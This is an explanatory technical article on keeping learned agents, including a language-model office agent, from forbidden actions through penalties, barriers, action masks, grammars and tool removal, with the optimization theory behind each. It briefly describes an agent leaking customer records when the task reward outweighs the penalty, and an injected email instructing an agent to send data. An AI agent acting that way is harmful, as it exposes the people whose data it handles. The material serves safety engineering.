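# Making Forbidden Actions Impossible or Penalizing Them in Learned Agents

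## What does it mean to make an action unreachable?

A learned agent is a program that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired in training rather than by instructions somebody wrote. The rule is usually stored in a neural network, and nobody can tell from inspecting the network what the agent will do in every situation. This matters most when there is something the agent must never do. Designers have two broad options. They can penalize the forbidden action during training so that the agent learns to avoid it, or they can build the agent so that the action is not among those it can take.

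Much of the literature on both approaches belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) trace discussion of risk in the field to at least the 1990s and report that most of its safety research relies on costs.

Suppose a language model works as an office agent that reads an employee's mail, looks things up in a customer database and writes messages. It must not send customer records outside the company. One remedy is to penalize the agent, so that it loses points in training whenever it sends a record to an outside address. The other is to make sending a record outside unreachable, so that none of the agent's available actions would do it. The send function might accept only colleagues' addresses, or there might be no send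 function.

### How an agent picks an action

The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. For every action the network computes a raw score, the *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(l_a)}{\sum_b \exp(l_b)}$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $l_a$ the logit of action $a$. Suppose the office agent has a file of customer records open and four possible next actions: reply to a colleague, save a draft, send the file to an outside address, or ask the employee. If all four logits equal 1.0, each action gets a probability of 0.25. (The numbers are those of a toy example that Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use for a game-playing agent.)

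The *reward* is the score the agent receives after acting, and training tries to maximize the expected total reward. A *policy gradient* method lets the agent act, then adjusts the network to make actions followed by high reward more likely and those followed by low reward less likely. If the agent replies to the colleague and earns a reward of 1, the gradient on the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the update raises the logit for replying and lowers the other three.

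So far there is no rule about customer records anywhere. A *constrained decision problem* adds one. In the form that Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives it, the agent should maximize expected reward while an expected cost stays within a budget:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

For the office agent, $J_C$ might count records sent outside and $d$ the number the company will tolerate. A stricter version defines an *allowed set* of actions for each situation $s$ and requires the policy to give zero probability to every other action. A policy that leaks one record in a thousand tasks can satisfy the budget version but violates the strict one. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formulates its problem in the strict way and contrasts this with treating safety as a cost.

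### Penalties

The simplest *penalty* is a fixed amount that training subtracts from the reward each time the agent does something forbidden. If finishing the task earns 1 point and sending the file outside loses 2, an agent that does both scores −1, and the gradient on the logits is (0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25). After one update with a step size of 1, the probability of sending the file falls from 25% to about 11%. Further penalties push it lower but never to zero, because softmax gives every action with a finite logit some probability. The agent also has to send the file before the penalty has any effect, which is less tolerable with real customers than in a simulation.

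An agent may still take a penalized action if it expects the reward to exceed the penalty. In Bista's example, an agent may choose to collide despite a 100-point penalty because it expects more reward elsewhere. Similarly, if the office agent can close a task worth 150 points only by sending the file, a 100-point penalty still leaves it with a net gain of 50.

Since the right price is hard to guess, designers often let training find it. The *Lagrangian* method multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight $\lambda$ and updates the weight as it goes:

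$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

If the agent leaks in 50 of 1,000 practice tasks and the budget is 10, the excess is 0.04 per task, and a step size $\eta$ of 10 raises the weight by 0.4. Once leaks fall below the budget, the weight can come down again. The agent may break the limit while the weight is still adjusting. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* that the method limits only the average, so single steps may exceed the limit.

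A *barrier* is a penalty that grows without bound as an allowed action approaches the limit. Suppose internal reports may include at most 50 customer records. The penalty would be small at 30 records and very large at 49. A barrier needs a quantity that can be closer to or farther from the limit, so it has no obvious use for a yes-or-no choice like whether to send a report at all.

The names in this area can mislead. Bista describes a "control barrier function" as usually working as a filter that moves a proposed action to the nearest one meeting a safety condition, which makes it a built-in limit. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to play chess using "verbalized action masking", which relies on a penalty despite its name. The prompt lists the permitted moves, but the model can still write any move. If it writes one that isn't on the list, a checking program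 gives it a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. They note that the best policy would give off-list moves a probability of zero only if the penalty went to infinity.

### Built-in limits

An *action mask* replaces the logit of each forbidden action with a huge negative number before the softmax (Huang and Ontañón suggest −100,000,000). With "send outside" masked, the office agent's probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. Masks are common in game-playing agents, where most actions are against the rules at any given moment. The full action list for the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries, including purchases the player cannot currently afford.

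Masks suit actions chosen from a list, but when an action is a quantity, a designer can use a *mapping onto the allowed set*, also called a reparameterization. This is a fixed function that turns any number the network outputs into an allowed action. To limit a report to 50 records, for example, the function could be 50 times the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. An output of 0 then gives 25 records, an output of 2 gives about 44, and no output gives more than 50. When the allowed set has an awkward shape, the function itself may have to be learned. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work by Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, who trained an invertible network to map points from a simple space to allowed actions. Training such a network requires many examples of allowed actions in advance, and these are hard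 to generate when the limits are complicated.

*Projection* leaves the network free to propose anything and replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest allowed action:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_{a' \in A(s)} \lVert a' - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2$$

where $A(s)$ is the allowed set. A proposal of 80 records becomes 50. "Nearest" needs a measure of distance, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that a list of separate actions may not have one. (Which colleague is nearest to an outside address?) In that case a designer can substitute a random allowed action or a fixed fallback, such as saving the message as a draft.

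A language model's action is a piece of text, which the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An *output grammar* describes the permitted texts. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, during generation, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets every other token's logit to minus infinity. This is again an action mask, applied at every token. For the office agent, the grammar might permit only staff addresses in the recipient field.

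Grammars differ greatly in how much they restrict. A schema for JSON, a common format for structured data, may fix only how an answer is written. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) observes that a list of ten tool names restricts which answers are possible, and that the answer most likely to be excluded is the one that calls no tool. The permitted list can also change as the text grows. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model write program code in which it could refer only to names the program had already declared. At one such reference, an ordinary grammar allowed 32,451 possible first tokens, while theirs allowed only the declared names. They note that the guarantee covers "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers."

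Finally, a designer can *remove a tool*. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) describe a case close to the office agent, in which an agent only has to summarize an email and so doesn't need functions for sending, forwarding or deleting. If it has those functions and reads an attacker's message containing instructions addressed to it, safety depends entirely on the model refusing to follow them. Their system withholds the send function until a trusted source has confirmed the recipient, so the allowed set changes with the situation. They contrast this with guardrails, which judge a call after the agent has attempted it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) uses training instead, teaching agents to get by with low-privilege tools and use powerful ones only as a last resort, though the powerful tools remain available.

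### Limits in training and limits added later

A designer can apply a built-in limit from the first step of training or add it afterward. The resulting agents can differ even if the limit is identical.

The four logits show why. Suppose the mask is on during training and the agent earns 1 point for replying to its colleague. The gradient is now (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), with a zero for the masked action. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so the training is sound. It just tells the network nothing about sending files outside. Apply that one update with a step size of 1, take the mask off, and the probability of sending is 23%, hardly below where it began. The single penalized update brought it down to 11%. (In a real network the logits share weights, so the masked one will drift, but no reward for sending steers it.)

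Adding the limit only at deployment creates a different problem. The policy learned in an environment where sending worked, and was perhaps rewarded, so it may keep trying to send. Bista notes that a policy trained without the filter may never learn to act safely by itself, while one trained with it may come to depend on it. Limits on language-model agents are often added after training. Iyer and Babu's method involves no training, and grammar software works on models that others have already trained.

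Where the limit is applied in the training loop also matters. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes projection a layer of the policy, so the gradient passes through it. Chen and colleagues, who train controllers for heating and ventilation, put projection in the environment instead. Their learning algorithm attributes the result to the action the policy proposed, even when the building received a different one.

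### Forbidding an action and forbidding an outcome

A rule can forbid an action, such as calling the send function with an outside address, or an outcome, such as customer records leaving the company. The company cares about the outcome, but masks, grammars and tool lists restrict only actions, so somebody has to translate the forbidden outcome into rules about actions.

In a building, a limit on temperature can be translated into a limit on actions. Chen and colleagues require every zone's temperature to stay inside a comfort band, while the policy sets airflow and reheating. A heat-balance model predicts the temperature five minutes ahead for any setting. For a given supply-air temperature, the settings predicted to keep a zone in its band form a polygon, which is the allowed set. The actual temperature can still leave the band if the prediction is wrong. If the polygon is empty, the policy's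 original action is used unchanged.

In the general method Krasowski and colleagues describe, an action counts as safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and leaves a safe way to continue. The check may reject harmless actions, but it must never pass a harmful one. This requires a model that covers everything relevant to safety, and they say the method does not apply without one. It is hard to see how to build such a model for an office, since it would have to cover what colleagues do with a message, where a shared folder synchronizes to, and what a series of permitted tool calls can do together. Designers in robotics and driving often settle for a weaker standard that excludes unavoidable violations caused by others. By that standard, an office agent is not at fault if a colleague forwards its internal summary to a competitor.

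Penalties have an advantage here because training can penalize the outcome directly, without a model of how actions cause it. Someone still has to notice the outcome, and the agent receives no penalty for a leak that nobody detects.

"Unreachable" always means unreachable through a described interface, such as a list of actions, a grammar, or a set of tools with specified arguments. The agent may still be able to reach the same result another way, and the description often covers less than it appears to. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments, an action had eight components and the mask covered two, so the agent could still pick an invalid action through the other six. Iyer and Babu's guarantee assumes that the software between the model and the tools rejects calls to hidden tools. It does not cover bad arguments to a tool the agent is allowed to use.

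*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a designer can limit an agent: which tools it sees, whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments it may pass, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent inherits. If the office agent needs to email suppliers, for example, the designer can't hide the send function at the first level or block all outside addresses. The agent can then send a supplier the whole customer table unless the designer restricts attachments or blanks out customer fields before the model reads them.

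## What do penalties and barriers do near the limit?

Penalties and barriers both make a limit part of the agent's score. This causes trouble mainly near the limit, which is often where the reward is highest, since a limit needs enforcing only if the agent has a reason to approach it. Mathematicians worked out much of what happens there in the 1960s, and a problem with only two variables illustrates most of it.

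Suppose a delivery robot has a speed $a$ and a sideways drift $b$. Speed earns reward, drift costs reward, and the speed must not exceed 1:

$$\max_{a,b}\ a - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \le 1$$

The best choice is clearly $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, but it is harder to tell how close training gets to that point, and how long it takes, when the robot learns about the limit only through its score.

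### A barrier stops short and a penalty overshoots

A log barrier with weight $m$ adds $m\log(1-a)$ to the score. The *slack* is the distance left before the limit, $s = 1 - a$. The score peaks where the pull toward higher speed equals the push back from the barrier:

$$1 - \frac{m}{s} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = m$$

So the robot settles at a speed of $1 - m$. The curvature of the score in the $a$ direction is $m/s^2$, which at that point equals $1/m$.

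A quadratic penalty with weight $r$ subtracts $\tfrac{r}{2}(a-1)^2$ only when the speed $a$ is above 1. The robot settles where $1 - r(a-1) = 0$, which gives a speed of $1 + 1/r$, and the curvature there is $r$. This is slightly too fast for every finite $r$, whereas the barrier leaves the robot slightly too slow.

Curvature limits the step size. Near the solution, each gradient update with step size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta h$, where $h$ is the curvature. If $\eta h$ is more than 2, the distance grows. The drift $b$ has a curvature of only 1 and could be updated with large steps, but it must use the same step size as the speed.

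| Error in speed | Barrier weight $m$ | Penalty weight $r$ | Curvature in $a$ | Stable step size | Updates to cut drift 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | below 0.02 | about 230 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,000 | below 0.0002 | about 23,000 |

The last column assumes a step size just under the stable maximum. Making the speed 100 times more accurate makes training take 100 times as long, and all the extra time goes into correcting the drift, which is unrelated to the limit.

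The *conditioning* of the problem is the ratio of its steepest to its flattest curvature, here 100 and then 10,000. Forsgren, Gill and Wright (2002) prove in *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* that this pattern is general. Near a well-behaved solution, a barrier produces one steep direction for each limit the solution touches. The curvature in these directions is proportional to $1/m$, while the curvature in the remaining directions stays about the same.

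### The push from the barrier and the reward it gives up

At slack $s$, the barrier pushes back with a force of $m/s$. *Interior-point methods*, a textbook chapter by Boyd and Vandenberghe, compares this to a particle in a force field, where each limit repels the particle with a force inversely proportional to its distance. With $m = 0.01$, the force is 1 at a slack of 0.01, which exactly cancels the pull of the reward. At a slack of 0.0001, the force is 100, and a single update with a step size of 0.01 cuts the robot's speed from 0.9999 to about 0.01.

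A step can also carry the robot past the limit. With a step size of 0.05 and a slack of 0.03, the robot's speed rises by about 0.033 and ends up above the limit, where the logarithm, and therefore the score, is undefined. Optimization software avoids this by calculating the distance to the limit before taking a step. For linear limits, Forsgren and colleagues mention a common rule of going at most 99% of the way.

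The barrier also makes the solution conservative. The robot drives at $1 - m$ and loses $m$ units of reward. For convex problems (those whose shape guarantees that any local optimum is also the global optimum), Boyd and Vandenberghe show that the total loss is at most the number of limits times $m$. With fifty limits and a weight of 0.01, the loss could be up to 0.5. This bound does not extend to neural networks, whose training problems are not convex.

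The loss in reward can be small even when the distance from the limit is not. Forsgren and colleagues give the example of minimizing $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ when $x$ may not be negative. The best point, $x = 0$, lies on the limit but would be best even without it. A barrier with weight $m$ moves the solution to $\sqrt{m}$. A weight of 0.0001 puts $x$ at 0.01, which is 100 times farther from the limit than in the robot problem, but raises $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ by only 0.00005.

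### What the limit costs

If the robot's limit rose from 1 to 1.01, its best reward would rise by 0.01. The extra reward per unit of loosening is the limit's *shadow price*, here 1. A designer with several limits might want to know their shadow prices, since keeping a limit with a high shadow price sacrifices a lot of reward, and training will push the agent against it.

The ratio of the barrier weight $m$ to the slack $s$ estimates the shadow price without extra computation. At the robot's solution the slack equals $m$, so the ratio is 1, which is the shadow price. If each unit of speed were worth 5 points instead, the robot would settle at a slack of $m/5$ and the ratio would be 5. In general, as $m$ shrinks, the ratio at the solution approaches the Lagrange multiplier, the value that the adjustable weight $\lambda$ should reach in the Lagrangian method. Forsgren and colleagues prove this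 under conditions that include having some point strictly inside every limit. The estimate is only good once the robot has settled. If the slack is 0.001 and $m$ is 0.01 halfway through training, the ratio is 10, although the true price is still 1.

The shadow price also gives the classical reply to the complaint that a penalty is exact only when it is infinite. That complaint holds for the quadratic penalty, which is nearly flat just past the limit, so a small violation costs almost nothing. An *exact penalty* charges a constant rate from the first bit of excess:

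$$a - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 - r\,\max(0,\ a-1)$$

Below the limit, going faster gains 1 point per unit of speed. Above it, going faster gains $1 - r$. If $r$ is more than 1, the best speed is exactly 1, with no overshoot and no gap. If $r$ is less than 1, the robot does best by accelerating forever. The threshold is the shadow price. (The office agent that ignored a 100-point penalty for the sake of a 150-point task was on the wrong side of a similar threshold.)

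But the exact penalty has a kink at the limit, and gradient methods handle kinks badly. With $r = 2$ and a step size of 0.01, the slope is +1 below the limit and −1 above it, so the speed can bounce between 0.995 and 1.005 indefinitely, over the limit half the time. Smaller steps shrink the bounce, but it disappears only if the step size shrinks toward zero. The designer must also guess the shadow price in advance. Setting $r$ very high to be cautious can cause large overcorrections. With $r = 100$, one update from 1.005 drops the speed to 0.015, and the robot then needs almost 100 updates to get back.

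### Why Newton's method copes and noisy gradients do not

Barrier methods were a standard tool in the 1960s, but bad conditioning led to their decline. Late in that decade, Lootsma and Murray independently showed that the conditioning worsens without bound near the solution. In the 1970s, newer methods displaced barrier methods "nearly to the point of oblivion" (Wright, 2005, *The interior-point revolution in optimization*). In 1984, Karmarkar announced a fast method for linear programming, the problem of optimizing a linear quantity under linear limits. Barrier methods returned to use after other researchers showed a year later that Karmarkar's method was formally equivalent to a log barrier method.

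The conditioning was still bad, but it turned out to be mostly harmless to *Newton's method*, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. Near the robot's solution with $m = 0.01$, it divides the slope for speed by 100 and the slope for drift by 1, so both reach their targets together. Forsgren and colleagues explain that rounding errors don't ruin the calculation either, because they fall almost entirely in the steep directions, where the division makes them smaller.

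Related methods get some of the same benefit without computing every curvature. BFGS, for example, builds up an estimate of the curvature as it runs. *Fast Linear Convergence of Randomized BFGS* (Kovalev, Gower and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for one class of statistical models, a randomized version started close enough to the solution can converge at a rate that hardly depends on conditioning.

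The classical barrier method did have a different flaw, which appears when its weight is reduced. In practice, the method begins with a large weight and reduces it in stages, starting each stage from the previous answer. Suppose the robot has settled at a slack of 0.01 and the weight drops from 0.01 to 0.001. The next Newton step increases the speed by $s^2/m - s = 0.09$, from 0.99 to 1.08, well over the limit of 1. The step is too large because the method estimates the limit's shadow price as $m/s$. Cutting the weight by a factor of 10 cuts that estimate from 1 to 0.1, so the method badly underestimates the shadow price for one step.

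*Primal-dual* methods fix this by treating the multiplier $\lambda$ as a separate unknown and requiring that $\lambda s = m$. When the weight drops, $\lambda$ stays at 1, and one step takes the slack from 0.01 to 0.001. According to the *Convex Optimization* lecture slides by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, these methods need the same computation per step as the barrier method and are more efficient when high accuracy is needed. Even the plain barrier method does well if the weight is reduced in stages. In an example from the slides with 100 limits and 50 variables, it shrinks the gap from 100 to 0.000001. The slides report that such problems take tens of Newton steps in practice.

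Hamad and Hinder (2026) note in *An adaptive interior-point method with backtracking line search for convex constrained optimization* that standard analyses require the curvature to change at a bounded rate, which a log barrier violates. They prove that a cautious version of Newton's method still gets within $\epsilon$ of the best value in roughly $\epsilon^{-2/3}$ steps on smooth convex problems. By that bound, 100 times more accuracy takes about 22 times as many steps, whereas the robot's gradient updates increased 100-fold.

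Learned agents seldom get these benefits, because they estimate the gradient from a limited number of attempts and the estimate is noisy. If the slope for speed is off by 1, a step size of 0.01 turns that error into a movement of 0.01, which is the robot's entire slack at $m = 0.01$. A step size of 0.001 limits the movement to a tenth of the slack, but then cutting the drift 100-fold takes about 4,600 updates. Newton's method doesn't remove the noise. Since the drift has a curvature of 1, an error of 1 in its slope becomes an error of 1 in the drift. Newton's method also uses the matrix of curvatures, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

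Dezfulian and Wächter (2024), in *On the Convergence of Interior-Point Methods for Bound-Constrained Nonlinear Optimization Problems*, study interior-point methods on noisy problems, where they write that performance "can be erratic". Their remedy is to accept a step that seems to make the score slightly worse, as long as noise could explain the difference. Under their assumptions, the method reaches a region around a solution of the barrier problem and gets no closer, but the region shrinks as the noise does. The method can still identify which limits the solution touches. However, their analysis relies on computing the barrier itself exactly. This is easy when the limit is a simple bound like $x \ge 0$ on a known quantity, such as a robot's speed, but a barrier on how often an agent leaks records can't be computed exactly because the leak rate is unknown.

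### Budgets that an agent can only estimate

When the limit is a budget $d$ on the expected cost $J_C$, the slack is the unused part, $d - J_C$. Interior-point policy optimization adds a log barrier, $m\log(d - J_C)$, to the expected reward. Suppose the office agent leaks in 10 of every 1,000 tasks on average and its budget is 13. The agent is within budget, but about one in five batches of 1,000 practice tasks will contain 13 or more leaks by chance. In those batches the estimated slack is zero or negative, so the barrier is undefined.

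If the budget is zero, the barrier is undefined in every batch, because costs cannot be negative and even a perfect agent has a slack of exactly zero. Barrier theory assumes that some policy lies strictly inside the limit, and here none does. A barrier can enforce "never drive faster than 1", because the robot can drive slower than 1, but a barrier on expected cost cannot enforce "never leak a record" or a rule against illegal moves in a game.

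The Lagrangian method still runs with a zero budget, but its weight can no longer decrease, because each update adds $\eta J_C$ and $J_C$ is never negative. With a step size of 10, a batch with 50 leaks in 1,000 tasks raises the weight by 0.5, a later batch with one leak raises it by 0.01, and a batch with no leaks leaves it unchanged. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that this makes the result depend heavily on the starting weight. The agent may stay unsafe if the starting weight is too small, or stay overcautious permanently if it is too large.

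They compare their own method with ten earlier ones under a cost limit of zero. Several of the methods belong to the *trust-region* family, which caps how much the policy's action probabilities may change in one update. (These methods also rescale their steps, but according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy, which does not correct for the curvature of a penalty.) Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, searches the trust region for the highest-reward policy that meets the limit. If there is none, it makes a recovery update that reduces cost as fast as possible, without regard to reward. C-TRPO, the closest method in the comparison to a barrier method, adds a barrier term to the measure of how far the policy has moved, so that the trust region contains only safe policies. It also has a recovery phase like CPO's.

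Wagner and colleagues give a small example of how recovery can go wrong. The only way to earn the reward leads through a state where one action is safe and another is not. A good agent would enter the state and take the safe action. But entering the state less often also reduces the constraint cost, so CPO's updates never raise the probability of going there, and the agent never learns to collect the full reward.

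Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, requires less of each update. It estimates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires only a fixed fraction of it, 75% in the main experiments. If the best possible update would cut the expected cost from 20 to 12, SB-TRPO requires a cut of 6 and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. In practice, it computes one step that favors reward and one that favors safety, then mixes them. For an idealized version in finite environments, they prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable level and the reward to the highest achievable at that cost.

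The experiments cover seven simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with 20 million training steps and five runs per method. In Point Goal, a simple robot must reach targets while avoiding hazards. Car Circle is an easier task with a car-like robot. "Safe reward" is the average reward per episode, counting any episode with a violation as zero.

| Method | Point Goal: episodes without a violation | Point Goal: safe reward | Car Circle: episodes without a violation | Car Circle: safe reward |
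|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 99% | 7.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 86% | 7.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 81% | 11 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 99% | 0.96 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 | 97% | 0.54 |

On Point Goal, six of the ten earlier methods had fewer episodes with violations than SB-TRPO, but none of the six had a safe reward above 0.1. Of the two Lagrangian methods, one was less safe and the other earned almost nothing. This difference fits the argument about starting weights, but the two methods also use different update rules. Results varied a lot between runs. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian's 81% on Car Circle has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

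Wagner and colleagues attribute C-TRPO's low reward to its recovery phase rather than to the conservatism of a barrier. On Car Circle, most updates from both CPO and C-TRPO were at right angles to the direction of increasing reward or pointed away from it, while most of SB-TRPO's were at 60 to 70 degrees to it. This makes sense with a cost limit of zero, because a policy that ever incurs a cost is over the limit and sends the method back into recovery. Nobody measured curvature in these experiments, so they are not evidence that conditioning was the problem.

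When Wagner and colleagues loosened the cost limit to 15 for the earlier methods, the agents on the easier tasks became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, the reward rose modestly, but the agents again became clearly less safe.

Even C-TRPO, the safest method on Point Goal, broke the rules in 12% of episodes. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradients are partly responsible, since all the methods had violations. They recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards at deployment, but their comparison includes no agent with such safeguards.

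## Does building the limit into the parameters avoid these problems?

A designer can also build the limit into the robot's parameters without changing its score. Training then adjusts a number $u$, and a fixed function converts $u$ into a speed that cannot exceed 1. This reparameterization avoids some problems with penalties and barriers, because no value of $u$ breaks the limit and no barrier term keeps the robot away from it. But the gradient is multiplied by the function's slope, so it may become very small near the limit.

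### Two ways to write the slack

Suppose the designer writes the robot's slack, $s = 1 - a$, as $s = e^{-u}$, so that the speed $a$ is $1 - e^{-u}$. The slope of the score with respect to $u$ is then $e^{-u}$, which is the slack itself. *Gradient flow* is an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, so the parameters move smoothly through time. (With a small step size $\eta$, one unit of time takes $1/\eta$ updates.) Here it gives

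$$\frac{du}{dt} = s, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = -s\,\frac{du}{dt} = -s^2$$

A robot that starts at a standstill has a slack of $1/(1+t)$ at time $t$. The slack reaches 0.01 at time 99 and 0.0001 at time 9,999, so 100 times more accuracy still takes about 100 times as long, as it did with penalties and barriers. The conditioning hasn't improved either. The curvature is $s$ in $u$ and 1 in the drift, so the ratio is 100 when the slack is 0.01 and 10,000 when it is 0.0001.

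The limit now produces a flat direction instead of a steep one. The drift can take large steps and settles almost at once, while the speed approaches 1 slowly. Noise also does less damage. At a slack of 0.01, an error of 1 in the slope for speed becomes an error of 0.01 in the slope for $u$. Even with a step size of 1, that error changes the slack by only about 1%.

Now suppose the designer writes the slack as $s = u^2$. The slope of $1 - u^2$ is $-2u$, so

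$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2u, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = 2u\,\frac{du}{dt} = -4s$$

The slack falls exponentially, as $e^{-4t}$, and the curvature in $u$ is 2 at any distance from the limit. This is much better in both respects, but learning can get stuck at $u = 0$. For any reward, the slope with respect to $u$ is the slope with respect to speed times $-2u$, which is zero there. If the reward were $a - a^2$, for example, the best speed would be 0.5, but a robot at exactly $u = 0$ would drive at 1 and get no signal to slow down.

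A robot near but not at $u = 0$ moves away from it, because its slack follows $ds/dt = 4s(1-2s)$ and grows exponentially at first. The exponential map's slope is never zero, but its slack follows $ds/dt = s^2(1-2s)$, so it grows far more slowly when $s$ is small.

| Slack written as | Time to reach slack 0.01 | Time to reach slack 0.0001 | Time to slow from 0.9999 to 0.75 when 0.5 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
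| $e^{-u}$ | 99 | 9,999 | about 10,000 |
| $u^2$ | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Near the cap of 50 records, the sigmoid that limited the office agent's reports behaves like the exponential map. A network output of 10 gives 49.998 records, and lowering the output to 9 reduces the count by only 0.004.

### The geometry of a barrier without its offset

The exponential map is closely related to the log barrier. Suppose a function $q$ turns parameters $u$ into actions $x = q(u)$, and let $J$ be its *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each parameter. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the parameters moves the actions by

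$$\frac{dx}{dt} = J J^\top \nabla f(x)$$

where $f$ is the reward. *Mirror flow* is an older idea that works on the actions directly. The designer picks a strictly convex function $R$, the mirror function, and uses its curvature to measure distance, so that the actions move slowly where $R$ curves sharply:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left[\nabla^2 R(x)\right]^{-1} \nabla f(x)$$

The two flows are the same if the inverse Hessian (the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives) of $R$ equals $JJ^\top$. For the exponential map, $J = -s$ and $JJ^\top = s^2$, so $R$ must have curvature $1/s^2$. The log barrier, $-\log s$, has that curvature, and *Non-convex online learning via algorithmic equivalence* (Ghai, Lu and Hazan, 2022) uses this match as one of its examples. For the squared map, $JJ^\top = 4s$, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows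 that the mirror function is a form of entropy.

With distances measured this way, halving the slack from 0.02 to 0.01 covers the same distance as halving it from 1 to 0.5, and the limit is infinitely far away, so the robot never quite reaches it. But the barrier only determines how the robot moves. Its score is still the reward alone, so it doesn't stop at a slack of $m$ as it would if the score included a barrier.

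The equivalence requires a suitable mirror function, which Li and colleagues prove exists if the map is *regular* and *commuting* and meets a technical assumption. A map is regular if its outputs can always move in every direction, which fails for the squared map at $u = 0$. A map is commuting if following the gradient of one output and then another leads to the same place in either order. This holds whenever each output has its own parameters, as in the robot problem. It fails if the parameters are a matrix $U$ and the output is $UU^\top$, and Li and colleagues prove that no mirror function describes gradient flow in that case. The weights of a policy network affect all its outputs, so there is little reason to expect the map to be commuting.

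Sometimes the failure affects only timing. In *Optimization by Reparametrization*, Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026) study a small network that multiplies a matrix by a vector. It has no mirror function, but if its two layers start in balance, its outputs follow the path of a mirror flow at a speed that depends on their current values. They prove that such "time-warped" flows approach the minimum of a convex loss, with the gap shrinking at least as fast as $1/t$.

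The equivalence also weakens when the steps are finite. With the exponential map, one step of size 2 from a standstill takes $u$ from 0 to 2 and the robot's speed to 0.86. Mirror descent, the stepwise version of mirror flow, gives 0.67 with the log barrier as its mirror function. Natural gradient descent gives 2, which is twice the limit. Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro (2020), in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent*, explain that the last two methods approximate the same flow, but natural gradient descent holds the geometry fixed for the whole step. So barrier geometry alone does not keep the robot under the limit when steps are large, but the exponential map does. Ghai and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the parameters stays close to mirror descent if the steps are small, though in their log-barrier example the slack must stay above some fixed minimum.

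### Places where training stalls

The dead spot at $u = 0$ is a *spurious stationary point*, where the gradient for the parameters is zero even though a better allowed action is nearby. Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, prove that every smooth map onto a set with an edge, not just squaring, has such a point for some linear reward. For example, at a speed of 1 the robot may slow down but not speed up. If the map had a nonzero slope there, a small change in $u$ in one direction would slow the robot, and a small change in the other would push it over the limit. The slope therefore has to be zero. The theorem doesn't apply to the exponential map, but only because that map never reaches the edge.

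Ding and Wright (2023), in *On Squared-Variable Formulations*, identify these points by the wrong sign of their multipliers. In the example where 0.5 is the best speed, the shadow price at a speed of 1 would be −1, which would wrongly imply that the robot gains from a lower limit. The score is also at a minimum in $u$ at $u = 0$, so a small nudge in either direction sends the robot away from that point. Ding and Wright prove, for a broad class of objectives, that gradient descent with a small enough step size avoids such false solutions from almost every starting point. They also found squared variables "surprisingly competitive with standard methods" on problems such as linear programs.

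However, a guarantee for "almost every starting point" doesn't limit how long the method takes. Chen, Li and So (2024), in *Spurious Stationarity and Hardness Results for Bregman Proximal-Type Algorithms*, give an example in which an agent divides one unit between two options and only the first earns anything. Mirror descent with an entropy mirror function multiplies the odds in favor of the first option by a constant at each step. If the first option starts with a millionth of the unit and the step size is 0.1, reaching an even split takes about 138 steps. Starting closer to the corner where the first option gets nothing can make the delay arbitrarily long. They also construct a nonconvex problem in which the method starts at an ordinary point, drifts toward a bad corner and stays near it for an arbitrarily long time, while ordinary projected gradient steps move toward the best solution.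 Updates near such a corner are tiny, so someone watching the training could easily conclude that it had finished.

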